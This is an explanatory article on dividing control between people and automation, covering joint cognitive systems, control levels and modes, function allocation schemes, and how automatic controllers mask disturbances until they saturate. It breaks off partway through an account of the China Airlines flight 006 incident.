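# Dividing control between people and intelligent automation: role allocation, take-over and situation awareness in joint cognitive systems

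## What is a joint cognitive system, and at what levels does it control its work?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes its classic aim as replacing people in planning and problem solving as well as in manual control. Few automated systems run without people, though. Two pilots monitor an airliner's autopilot, a driver sits at the wheel of a car that can keep its lane, and an operator supervises an AI agent. In each case people and machines share control of one process, and someone has to decide who does what, who may change that arrangement, and how a person regains control when the machine meets conditions it cannot handle.

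Research on these questions comes mainly from human factors, the study of how people work with technology, and from its branch cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and machines as a single unit.

### Control, feedback and feedforward

Controlling a process means bringing it to a desired state and keeping it there despite disturbances. Erik Hollnagel (2024), a founder of cognitive systems engineering, calls whoever or whatever does the controlling a "regulator". A regulator can be a pilot, an aviation authority or a simple mechanism. His example of a mechanism is the centrifugal governor that James Watt introduced on his steam engines in 1788. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve; when it runs too slowly, they sink and open it. Before the governor, an operator adjusted the valve by hand.

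The governor works in a control loop in which it acts, the engine responds, and information about that response, called feedback, determines the next action. A regulator that relies on feedback alone can act only after an error occurs, so it always lags a little. Feedforward control acts earlier, on a prediction. For example, a driver who sees a hill ahead presses the accelerator before the car slows, at the risk of misjudging the hill. Engineers also call feedback control closed-loop and feedforward control open-loop, and most skilled work mixes the two.

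Any regulator loses control when something happens that it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. This is Hollnagel's everyday version of the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated in 1956. Watt's governor coped because a steam engine is deterministic and few things can happen to it, far fewer than can happen on a motorway.

### The joint cognitive system

Hollnagel defines a cognitive system in plain language as one that can perform in an orderly manner, which means that it can control what it does. People, organisations, the higher animals and some machines are all cognitive systems. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. A driver and an ordinary car therefore form one, even if nothing in the car is cognitive. The definition depends on what the combined system does, regardless of its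 components. Researchers have mostly applied the term to people and machines that control a process together.

*Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999; first published in 1983) contrasts this approach with a tradition that studied people and machines mainly at the physical and physiological level. Hollnagel also opposed the psychology of information processing, which looks for cognition inside one person's mind and treats the machine as something separate, reached through an interface. He argued that thinking at work usually involves several people and their tools, spread out in space or time, so studying one person's mind misses much of it.

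David Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* made the practical case for judging person and machine together, using an imaginary computer consultant. Its designers judge it by how often its solutions are correct. The user enters the requested data, receives a solution, and may accept or reject it. Even if the machine is excellent by its designers' standard, the pair may do badly, because the user is responsible for the outcome but has little means of telling a good answer from a poor one, and may end up accepting or rejecting everything. Woods also drew on analyses of automated alarms in which a person acts as second judge. The pair could do significantly better or significantly worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm went off, how busy the person was and how the person checked it. A designer cannot determine any of this from the machine's accuracy. Woods therefore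 proposed that the whole should perform better than either part could alone.

This is a good argument for measuring the person and machine together, but a weaker one against studying them separately, because predicting anything about the pair in the alarm analyses required facts about each.

### Four levels of control

A joint system usually controls several things at once. In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau describe driving as four simultaneous control loops. Their model came out of a project at the carmaker Saab in the early 2000s and applies Hollnagel's extended control model to driving.

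A driver on a motorway has a two o'clock flight to catch. Tracking consists of the small, continual movements of the wheel and pedals that keep the car in its lane and at 110 kilometres an hour. A skilled driver makes them with little thought. Regulating means setting the speed, the lane and the gap to the lorry in front that tracking must maintain. Overtaking the lorry is also regulating, and it involves several tracking loops at once, for speed, distance and sideways position.

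In monitoring, the driver follows the car's state in relation to its surroundings, including the fuel level, signs, traffic and roadworks warnings, and makes the plans that regulating carries out. For example, the driver decides to pass the lorry now because the airport exit is three kilometres off. Targeting sets the destination and the standards for the trip, such as arriving by one o'clock without a speeding fine. No instrument shows an error at this level, and the driver judges progress loosely, by the clock or a landmark, and sometimes by a sudden uneasy feeling about being on the wrong road.

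Hollnagel and colleagues characterise the levels as follows:

| Level | Type of control | Demand on attention | Time scale | Scope for automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Feedforward (goal setting) | High and concentrated | Minutes, mostly before the journey | Low |
| Monitoring | Feedback and feedforward | Low for the car itself, high for traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole journey | Low |
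| Regulating | Feedback and feedforward | High for uncommon manoeuvres | One second to one minute | Medium |
| Tracking | Feedback (compensating for errors) | None | Under one second, repeated continuously | High |

The attention and automation columns show that machines can most easily take over the work that needs the least attention from a skilled driver, leaving the person with the levels that need real attention. The automation column is the most dated because it describes the cars of the early 2000s. Navigation systems, for example, now choose the route and revise it on the way.

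Goals pass down through the levels. Suppose the airline moves the flight to half past one. The driver sets a new arrival time, plans to skip the fuel stop, raises the target speed, accepts shorter gaps, and makes sharper steering and braking corrections. Hollnagel and colleagues give much the same example, in which a new arrival time at the targeting level can lead to riskier manoeuvres.

Feedback passes from lower levels of control to higher ones. When the stability control brakes one wheel on a wet bend, the driver feels the car twitch, which is a disturbance to tracking. It reaches regulating when the driver slows down, and a larger disturbance reaches monitoring when the driver begins to wonder how much more of the road is wet. In aviation, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues trace such feedback to the top level in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, where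 it can change the goal. In the driving example, the driver might give up on catching the flight.

On this account, control is effective only when the joint system has it on every level at once. Keeping a car perfectly in its lane, for example, is not enough if the car is heading to the wrong airport.

The model can be applied to other work fairly easily. Woltjer and colleagues used it to study airline crews in a flight simulator. They classed the autopilot's movements of the control surfaces as tracking, a pilot's selection of heading or speed as regulating, a change to the planned flight path as monitoring, and the choice of another runway or airport as targeting. They tried three and five levels before agreeing on four, and for a second experiment they divided planning into short-term and long-term. Hollnagel and Woods had allowed for such changes in a 2005 book, where they called the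 assumption of multiple layers crucial but added that "the specific number of layers or loops is not".

For automation, a bigger limitation is that the loops show what the joint system has to do but not whether a person or a machine does it. *A framework for describing interaction* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) redrew the basic loop with a human half and a machine half to show delegation.

### Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour

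The best-known rival is an older scheme from 1983, in which Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, sorted human performance by how a person uses information. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, as when a driver holds a lane. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure triggered by a familiar sign, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead and eases off the accelerator. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when the person has no rule that applies. They then have to state the goal explicitly, work out a plan and test it, either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works.

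Moving from the second to the third is hard. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave to the US Congress after the 1979 accident. One operator had used the emergency procedure to interpret a reading that showed a high level, but that procedure assumed the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow when nobody had written one for what was happening.

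Hollnagel and colleagues object that models of this type place control on one level at a time. Their main example is the psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels and asked for a mechanism that would let control "switch from one level to the other". They argue that real drivers work on several levels at once rather than switching between them. A driver overtaking another car holds the car's position, carries out the manoeuvre and keeps track of the fuel and the arrival time, all at the same time. Hollnagel and colleagues make the same criticism of Rasmussen.

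The objection is valid against Michon's wording but only partly fair to Rasmussen. He wrote that in unfamiliar situations control "must move to a higher conceptual level", which sounds like a switch. But he captioned his diagram of the three levels with a warning that they "are not alternatives but interact", and he allowed that a person may analyse feedback at a higher level while carrying out a rule at a lower one.

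Hollnagel's levels also classify what is being controlled, while Rasmussen's classify how the person thinks about it, so a task at one of Hollnagel's levels can be handled at different levels of Rasmussen's. For example, a commuter who takes the usual road to work out of habit is setting a destination by rule, and a learner driver who works out how far to turn the wheel is tracking with full conscious effort.

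The two accounts do conflict on tracking, which the driving table lists as feedback control. Rasmussen held that simple feedback is rare in skilled movement because the senses are too slow, and that people mostly act on an internal model of what comes next, as in handwriting or sport. He cited an experiment in which people followed a target that moved back and forth. At somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second, they stopped correcting errors and began to generate the pattern themselves. A practised driver probably also steers into a bend partly before any error appears, in which case the table's entry is a simplification.

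Both schemes belong to cognitive systems engineering. Lundberg and Johansson describe two branches of the field, which they think have more similarities than differences. Rasmussen's branch is concerned mainly with the structures through which people control a process, and Hollnagel and Woods's mainly with the continuous activity of keeping the process within bounds.

### Control modes

A system can be active on all four levels and still have disorderly control. In Hollnagel's contextual control model, the single loop from which he built the extended model, four modes describe how orderly control is at a given time.

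In the strategic mode, the system has plenty of time, pursues several goals and uses models and predictions to choose its actions. In the tactical mode, it has adequate time, pursues fewer goals and relies on plans and experience. In the opportunistic mode, it has only just enough time for one or two competing goals and acts from habit or association, so it tends to respond next to the loudest alarm. In the scrambled mode, it has too little time, pursues a single goal and chooses actions almost at random. The driver bound for the airport might compare two routes over breakfast (strategic), follow the signs along the chosen one (tactical), switch to whichever lane is moving (opportunistic) and finally brake hard and jerk the wheel (scrambled).

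People's control depends on how much time they believe they have, rather than how much they actually have. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, explain how this effect can reinforce itself. In the scrambled mode, a wrong action uses up time and moves the goal further away, which increases panic. A right action brings the goal closer and makes the remaining time feel longer.

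They also tested the model with twenty-four teams of four people, most of them students. Each team spent about an hour balancing supply and demand in a simulated gas network, and a researcher assigned every minute of video to one of the modes. Of 280 changes of mode, all but five were between neighbours on the scale from strategic to scrambled, as Hollnagel had predicted. This is reasonably good support for the ordering, but a coder who has learned four ordered categories may tend to see gradual movement between them, and a second coder checked only three of the tapes. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coding scheme might explain why no team jumped between the two extremes.

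It is less clear whether a crew's control mode predicts its performance. In one of the simulated flights that Woltjer and colleagues studied, birds struck the aircraft and damaged three engines. Industry experts scored how many of seven desirable actions each crew took. A crew the researchers had classified as between tactical and strategic scored 71 per cent, and one between scrambled and opportunistic scored 29. But one tactical crew and one opportunistic crew both scored 57.

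### Situation awareness

Much of the research on automation uses another term, situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its usual meaning in a 1995 theory, which divides situation awareness into three components: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver on the motorway sees brake lights several cars ahead, understands that a queue is forming, and expects the lorry alongside to pull out.

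Researchers in Hollnagel's tradition, cognitive systems engineering, distrust the concept of situation awareness. According to Woltjer and colleagues, who work in that tradition, Hollnagel offered his control models as alternatives to the vocabulary of information processing, and they name situation awareness and mental workload as two popular examples of that vocabulary. Situation awareness, as Endsley defines it, is a state of one person's mind, whereas cognitive systems engineering studies what people and machines observably do together. Woltjer and colleagues therefore classified what the crews and their aircraft did and what the pilots told each other, rather than trying to measure what each pilot knew.

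That is a reasonable way to describe a crew at work, but experimenters still need a word for the difference between a driver who has noticed the queue ahead and one who has not. If the driver has stopped steering, the car behaves the same in both cases until the driver has to act.

### Bainbridge's paradox

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and cockpits some twenty years before the driving model, but her central paradox fits it well. Automation removes operators from control, then leaves them with a task that only someone already in control can do. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on things people get from controlling the process themselves. Hands-on control can expose a fault that an automatic controller would mask by compensating for it. It also gives operators a running picture of the process,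 which takes time to build, and keeps up skills that fade without use.

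## How is work divided between people and automation?

Role allocation, which much of the literature calls function allocation, means deciding which functions people perform, which automation performs, and who may change that division. Designers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, as Bainbridge described, allocate roles by default. Since 1951 researchers have proposed several more deliberate methods, which differ in how much of the decision they cover.

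### The Fitts list

The best-known method comes from ten American psychologists who were planning research on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people and the machines of the day did well:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
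| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Designers who divide work using lists of what people and machines do well assume that they can consider each function separately and assign it to whichever would perform it better. Such lists were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

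Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and they described some of their own statements as little better than informed opinion. Seventy-five years later, software recognises faces and retrieves relevant facts from very large collections of text, so at least two entries in the left-hand column no longer hold as written.

Fitts and colleagues also thought that ability should not be the only basis for dividing work. They argued that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and that someone who must step in during an emergency needs to understand the current traffic and what happened shortly before. They therefore wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, and recommended that machines monitor people rather than the reverse. Railways already worked this way, with staff keeping the trains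 moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute the claim about monitoring, and Fitts and colleagues listed it as a hypothesis to test. Their chapter thus contains a good part of Bainbridge's paradox, but later writers usually reproduce the table, which contains none of it.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, note that critics have also objected for decades that the list assigns each function to either a person or a machine, regardless of circumstances. A person may judge gaps in traffic better than a machine at 10 a.m. but worse at 3 a.m. after five hours of driving.

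### Levels and stages of automation

A two-column list has no place for a machine that does part of a job. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, described ten levels of automation for a single decision. In the version researchers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person in every case (7), only on request (8) or only when its program calls for it (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

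The scale lets a designer choose how much control a person keeps. For instance, software that proposes a new route to a pilot could wait for approval, or could change course unless the pilot vetoes it within ten seconds. But as Lundberg and Johansson point out, automation on the scale also communicates less as it becomes more autonomous, until it tells the person nothing about what it is doing. A designer could choose autonomy and communication separately, since a machine can act entirely alone and still report everything it does.

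*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a low or high level of automation. A blind-spot light in a car's mirror acquires and analyses information but leaves the other two stages to the driver, while an automatic emergency brake does all four. The designer proposes a level for each stage and first evaluates the proposal by its likely effects on people's workload, situation awareness, skills and complacency (how readily they stop checking the machine). The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

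Researchers later merged stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when automation covers more stages or has more authority within a stage. One system clearly has a higher degree than another if it is at least as high in every stage and higher in at least one. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 3 (full automation), the emergency brake scores (3, 3, 3, 3) and the blind-spot light scores (3, 2, 0, 0), so the brake has the higher degree. Ordinary cruise control, which works the throttle to hold the driver's chosen speed, might score (1, 1, 0, 3), and we cannot rank it against the light by this rule. Researchers usually give the later stages more weight because they are closer to acting on the world, which is a reasonable convention.

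Experimenters have used such models to predict how well people cope when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning accept David Kaber's objection that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The stages may still be useful as a vocabulary for listing options, which does not require them to predict performance.

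### The substitution objection

All these schemes assume that a function stays the same whether a person or a machine performs it. Dekker and Woods rejected this assumption, which critics call the substitution myth, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002). They argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A designer who decides only who does what therefore overlooks many of these effects. Dekker and Woods thought it more pressing to ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?"

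Automation can also add work, as it does in air traffic control. Lundberg and Johansson describe software that detects possible conflicts between aircraft in advance. It adds a window of information to the existing displays, so the controller now has to choose which source to consult when time is short. That choice would not appear on any list of functions to allocate, because nobody had to make it before the software was introduced.

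Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who developed an approach called coactive design, stress that automation creates new dependencies between people and machines. A machine that performs a function by itself still needs goals and corrections from people, and people still need its results in time and in a form they can use. Making the machine more autonomous changes these dependencies but does not remove them. Lundberg and Johansson, drawing on Bradshaw's work, add that people who do not understand what an automated system can and cannot do have little or no control over it.

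The objection also appears in guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA). Its *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) contrasts substitution with amplification, in which machine functions strengthen human ones and the controller stays active in the task. The guidance even cites Fitts in support, because he advised that controllers should have active roles.

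Designers still have to choose between proposals for dividing the work, however. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the Fitts list, judging it against six criteria for scientific theories and finding it an adequate approximation. Researchers also continue to test the list. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment on dividing the control of position and force between a person and a robot.

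A 2019 review by Emilie Roth and colleagues gives a broader answer. As *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) summarises it, role allocation is fundamentally about exploring a "trade-space" of alternative arrangements, and an effective method should identify the trade-offs.

Dekker and Woods have a strong case against comparing a person and a machine on one function and ignoring the rest, but comparison can still be useful. An air traffic authority can compare a control room that has the conflict software with one that does not, and include the extra work of choosing between displays. *Function allocation in complex systems* extends the comparison to the whole work system and argues that the people who commission and use a system should take part in the decision, along with its designers. Comparing whole arrangements requires a much fuller description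 of each one than a list of functions provides.

### The Joint Control Framework

Lundberg and Johansson built their Joint Control Framework to describe how people and machines share control. An analyst first maps the processes and the people and machines that control them, then identifies the levels at which they interact, and then plots the interactions over time.

The framework has six "levels of autonomy in cognitive control", which Lundberg and Johansson derived by comparing Hollnagel's four levels of control with Rasmussen's way of describing a technical system and with models of situation awareness. They split targeting in two and added a top level for recognising what kind of situation this is. Here is what each level might mean for someone who instructs a system that manages drone traffic:

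| Level | Closest level of control | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | None | Treat this flight as an emergency transport |
| 5. Effects | Targeting | Keep deliveries moving across the city |
| 4. Values | Targeting | Give low noise priority over speed |
| 3. Generic | Monitoring | Use the standard plan for a closed area |
| 2. Implementations | Regulating | Send these flights along the northern route at three o'clock |
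| 1. Physical | Tracking | Keep this drone on the ground |

The analyst then marks perception points, where a person can receive information about the process; decision points, where they can decide what to do; and action points, where they can affect the process. The notation, called the Score, has six parallel lines, one for each level, like a musical stave. Time runs from left to right, and each point goes on the line for its level.

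Lundberg and Johansson tried the Score on two episodes. In one, a controller in a simulated control tower clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (perception, level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (decision, level 6). The controller then reads the wind (perception, level 1) and checks it against the landing plan (decision, level 3). Finally, the controller scans the runway, decides that it is clear and tells the pilot. On the Score, every perception point lies on the bottom line and the decisions lie above it, because the controller must work out the larger situation from individual objects.

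The other episode comes from a prototype for managing drones over a city. The operator sees congestion on a heat map and sets a limit on it, and the automation grants fewer take-offs. Perception, decision and action all lie at level 4. If the operator could only stop drones one at a time, the action points would drop to level 1 while the decision stayed at level 4, and the operator would have to predict how grounding particular drones would change congestion across the city. Even with the limit, an operator who doubts the automation has to look at the lower levels to see how it arrived at its figures.

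A designer can use the framework to choose the level at which people should see, decide and act at each moment. For example, it can reveal that a control panel displays the right quantity but gives people no way to change it. It does not predict which of two arrangements will perform better. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledge that they had not yet applied it in a completed design cycle or compared the effort it takes with that of other methods.

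### Sharing, trading and the right to act

People and automation can trade control or share it. In traded control, one of them performs a function until handing it over to the other, as when a driver switches off the automatic steering and takes the wheel. In shared control, both act on the function at once, as when a motor adds a gentle force to the wheel while the driver steers. The choice is contentious in driving, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set it out as a debate in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

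A single car can share control of steering with its driver while trading control of speed. According to Lundberg and Johansson, older models seem to assume a simpler arrangement, with one automated system, one level of automation, and either the person or the machine acting on the process. Palanque, in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, similarly complains that research on human-machine teams has mainly considered one operator with one automated system.

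A complete allocation also has to separate ability, authority and responsibility. Ability is what a person or machine can do. Merat and Louw, following Frank Flemisch and colleagues, describe authority as what each party may or may not do, and responsibility as being accountable for one's actions. The Fitts list deals only with ability, and Sheridan and Verplank's levels mainly with authority. Authority is especially important in adaptive automation, where the machine itself may change the division of work.

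Detecting a problem, acting on it, being responsible for the outcome and being in control are often divided between people and machines. When an aircraft's ground proximity system issues a "pull up" warning, the system has detected the danger, but the pilot moves the controls and remains responsible for the flight. Yet the pilot has no real alternative to obeying. Lundberg and Johansson conclude that in such a case the machine is effectively in control of the pilot.

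Safety analysis for cars contains a more worrying mismatch. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, give the formula for risk in the industry standard ISO 26262:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is the frequency of a hazardous event, S is the severity of the harm, and C is controllability, or how well the people in danger could react in time to avoid the harm. The method assumes that the driver is in the control loop and always aware of the situation. If automation has taken the driver out of the loop, it may have weakened the ability to react that the calculation relies on.

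Merat and Louw illustrate the danger of unclear responsibility with their own simulator study, in which the automation failed without warning. In one drive, people watched the road and read roadside signs aloud. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever, and they took longer to resume control and left their lane significantly more often. This is better evidence about distraction than about responsibility, because the automation failed without warning in both drives and the screen task was the main difference between them.

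They also suggest that the longer the automation has been running, the less authority people should have to resume control, because their attention, awareness and skill may all have declined. This makes sense for a drowsy driver in a car that is driving itself well. It is harder to accept if that driver is still responsible for a car they may not control.

### Who does what when a car overtakes?

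Suppose the driver on the way to the airport has a car that steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has set a speed of 110 kilometres an hour, but the car has slowed to 90 behind a lorry, and the driver decides to overtake. The system cannot change lanes by itself and has no rear-facing sensor. The driver remains responsible for safety throughout.

| Level | Driver | System | No clear owner |
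|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Aims to arrive by one o'clock without a fine | None | None |
| Monitoring | Follows the traffic and plans when to pass | Detects lane markings and the vehicle ahead | Noticing that the system is about to reach its limits |
| Regulating | Chooses the lane and the maximum speed | Adjusts the speed and the gap ahead | Matching the car's speed to traffic coming up behind |
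| Tracking | Steers across the line | Steers within the lane and works the throttle and brakes | Steering just after the lane change |

Every cell in the middle columns looks sensible, and the division roughly follows the Fitts list. The trouble lies in what falls between them.

At the regulating level, a faster car may be approaching in the lane that the driver wants. In an ordinary car, the driver would look in the mirror and either accelerate hard enough to fit in ahead of it or wait. Here the system controls the throttle but has no information about what is behind, which only the driver can see. Once the lorry is out of its path, the system accelerates at the rate its designers chose. The driver can override it, but first has to notice that the rate is wrong.

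At the tracking level, whether the driver and the automatic steering share or trade control during a lane change depends on the design. They share it for a moment if the driver steers against the automatic steering as the car crosses the line, and trade it if the automatic steering switches itself off. Some systems resume once the car is in the new lane, while others wait for the driver to switch them back on. A driver who wrongly expects the system to resume may let go of the wheel while it is off, even though both the driver and the system are able to steer.

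A driver monitoring the automation is responsible for noticing when it leaves its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it can do its task. Roadworks that have removed the lane markings may fall outside that envelope, but the driver may not know which markings the sensors need. When Monkhouse and colleagues tried to divide the driver's part of their model between a human and a machine, they found a stark difference in how the two would perceive the same environment. The system may therefore be unable to follow a road that looks easy to the driver.

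There may also be no one responsible for passing information between levels. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a cyclist who speeds up to overtake another and notices, before reaching the intended speed, that the bicycle is close to slipping. The same person balances the bicycle and chooses the speed, so they can take the risk into account at once. In a car whose automation makes small steering corrections, the driver still decides whether to continue overtaking. If the road becomes slippery, the driver may find out late unless the designers have made the system pass that information on.

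## Why does automated routine control fail when the situation changes?

Tracking suits automation because designers can specify the whole task in advance: a target, such as the middle of the lane, a sensor that measures how far the car is from it, and a motor that reduces the distance. This works only if the target is sensible, the sensor is accurate and the motor has its usual effect. On ice, turning the wheels changes the car's direction less than it should. A driver steering by hand would notice having to steer more and slow down, but automatic steering may just correct harder. A strong crosswind uses up part of the available steering even on a straight road. If a speed sensor reads low, cruise control will hold the false reading at the set speed while the car goes too fast. More precise tracking does little to help in such conditions. Someone has to decide whether 110 kilometres an hour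 is still a reasonable speed, or whether to believe the speedometer.

The same thing can happen with a flight plan. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a Boeing 737 crew who had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet but were told by air traffic control to level off at 29,000. They did so but did not update the cruise altitude stored in the flight management computer, and the aircraft failed to start down when it reached the planned point of descent. By the time the crew found the cause, the aircraft's speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, triggering an air traffic control alert. The equipment was working, but the computer was following a plan that the controller's instruction had made out of date.

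### Outside the operating envelope

Automation that works very well throughout its operating envelope can perform very badly just beyond it. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls this rapid fall-off or collapse in performance brittleness. Suppose the lane markings on a motorway fade over several kilometres. A person driving manually finds the lane harder to see and starts to rely on the kerb or the car in front. A camera system might keep the car centred until the contrast drops below what its software needs, then lose the lane or follow a line of tar. Until then, the driver may notice nothing unusual in the steering.

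A system can warn of limits that its designers foresaw and gave it a way to measure, such as faded paint, but it cannot warn that an assumption nobody wrote down has stopped being true.

People may leave automation on even when it is visibly doing the wrong thing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes two earlier accidents in which the Board had found this. In both, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, a DC-10 airliner ran off the end of the runway after landing. On each approach, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, kept the aircraft well above the speed the crew had entered, and the crew went on using it. At Boston, the aircraft touched down about 2,800 feet past the start of the runway.

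### How a correction hides a disturbance

A controller can also fail while appearing to work perfectly. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, so that "trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". A simple model shows how this happens, using illustrative numbers that do not describe a particular aircraft.

An autopilot is keeping an aircraft's wings level while something tries to roll it to one side. The disturbance grows steadily. If nothing opposed it, the aircraft would be rolling at a rate d(t) = rt after t seconds. With r = 0.1 degrees per second squared, that is 1 degree per second after ten seconds and 6 degrees per second after a minute. The autopilot applies a correction, u, in the opposite direction, so the bank angle φ changes at the rate

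dφ/dt = d(t) − u(t)

Many autopilots and industrial controllers use some form of proportional-integral control, in which the correction has two terms:

u(t) = k_p φ(t) + k_i ∫φ dt

The proportional term depends on the present error, which is the bank angle, since the target is zero. The integral term adds up all the error so far, so it keeps increasing the correction as long as any error remains. The constants k_p and k_i set how strongly the autopilot responds to the present error and the accumulated error, respectively.

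Take k_p = 1 per second and k_i = 0.5 per second squared. Within about ten seconds the bank angle stops changing. From then on the correction must equal the disturbance, and so must grow at the same rate, r. Since the bank angle is constant, the proportional term is constant too, and all the growth comes from the integral term, which increases by k_i φ every second. Therefore k_i φ = r, and the steady error is

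φ = r / k_i = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 degrees

A pilot watching the bank angle sees the same fifth of a degree after ten seconds and after sixty, while the autopilot's correction grows from 1 degree per second to 6. If the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and its correction disappears at once, the aircraft starts to roll at 6 degrees per second and passes 30 degrees of bank in less than five seconds.

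A pilot flying by hand would have had to turn the control wheel further and further to keep the wings level, and would probably have wondered why. Even if nobody had touched the controls, the aircraft would have banked 5 degrees after ten seconds, while still rolling at only 1 degree per second. An autopilot with no integral term would also have revealed the problem, because the bank would have reached almost 6 degrees after a minute. A more accurate autopilot hides the problem, because the better a controller holds a quantity at its target, the less anyone can learn about a disturbance by watching that quantity.

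Operators of the power grid in north-eastern Ohio faced a similar difficulty before the blackout of August 2003, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. The grid deteriorated over several hours, but its voltage fell only moderately because generators were holding it up by producing large amounts of reactive power, the part of their output that supports voltage without doing useful work. The generators were at or near their limits, and the first significant outage came when one shut down because its reactive output was so high. Reactive output would have been a much better indicator than voltage of how close the grid was to collapse.

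Bainbridge concluded that automatic controls should also watch for unusual movements in the variables they handle. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because gradual failure is hard to notice. She therefore thought designers should not copy "graceful degradation", the tendency to get worse gradually, which Fitts-style lists counted as an advantage of people over machines.

### Running out of control authority

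Control authority is the largest correction a controller can apply. Suppose the autopilot in the example can oppose a roll of at most 4 degrees per second.

| Time | Roll rate the disturbance would cause | Bank with unlimited authority | Bank with authority limited to 4 degrees per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 degree/s | 0.2 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
| 40 s | 4 degrees/s | 0.2 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
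| 50 s | 5 degrees/s | 0.2 degrees | 5.2 degrees |
| 60 s | 6 degrees/s | 0.2 degrees | 20.2 degrees |

For forty seconds the two autopilots give identical results. Then the limited one can add no more correction, and the bank grows faster and faster. Woods (2019) calls it saturation when a system exhausts its range of responses. Researchers call the whole pattern decompensation. In a long first phase, automatic control compensates for a growing disturbance, and in a short second phase it no longer can.

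Even in the second phase, the roll rate understates the problem. After sixty seconds the aircraft is rolling at only 2 degrees per second, because the autopilot is still cancelling 4 of the 6 degrees per second at which it would otherwise roll. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot to deal with the roll, the rate immediately triples to 6 degrees per second.

Some automation keeps applying its maximum correction after it reaches its limit. Other systems disengage by themselves and return control to the person when the process is hardest to control. An abrupt disengagement is obvious, so in a sense it meets Bainbridge's demand, but it comes too late to be of much use. It would help the person more to know that the correction is growing while the automation still has some authority left, which depends largely on display design. Stress and lack of practice also affect how people cope with a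 sudden disengagement, as they did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. After almost ten hours in the air, it was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco. The autopilot was steering, and a performance management system controlled altitude through the autopilot and speed through the throttles.

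The aircraft's speed rose and fell in light turbulence, and the performance management system moved the throttles back and then forward again. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outer engine on the right wing, stayed at low power and stopped burning fuel about a minute and a half later. The thrust was now unbalanced and tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Boeing instructed pilots in its training manual to correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only hold the left wing down with the ailerons and spoilers, and only as much as a pilot could by turning the control wheel about 23 degrees.

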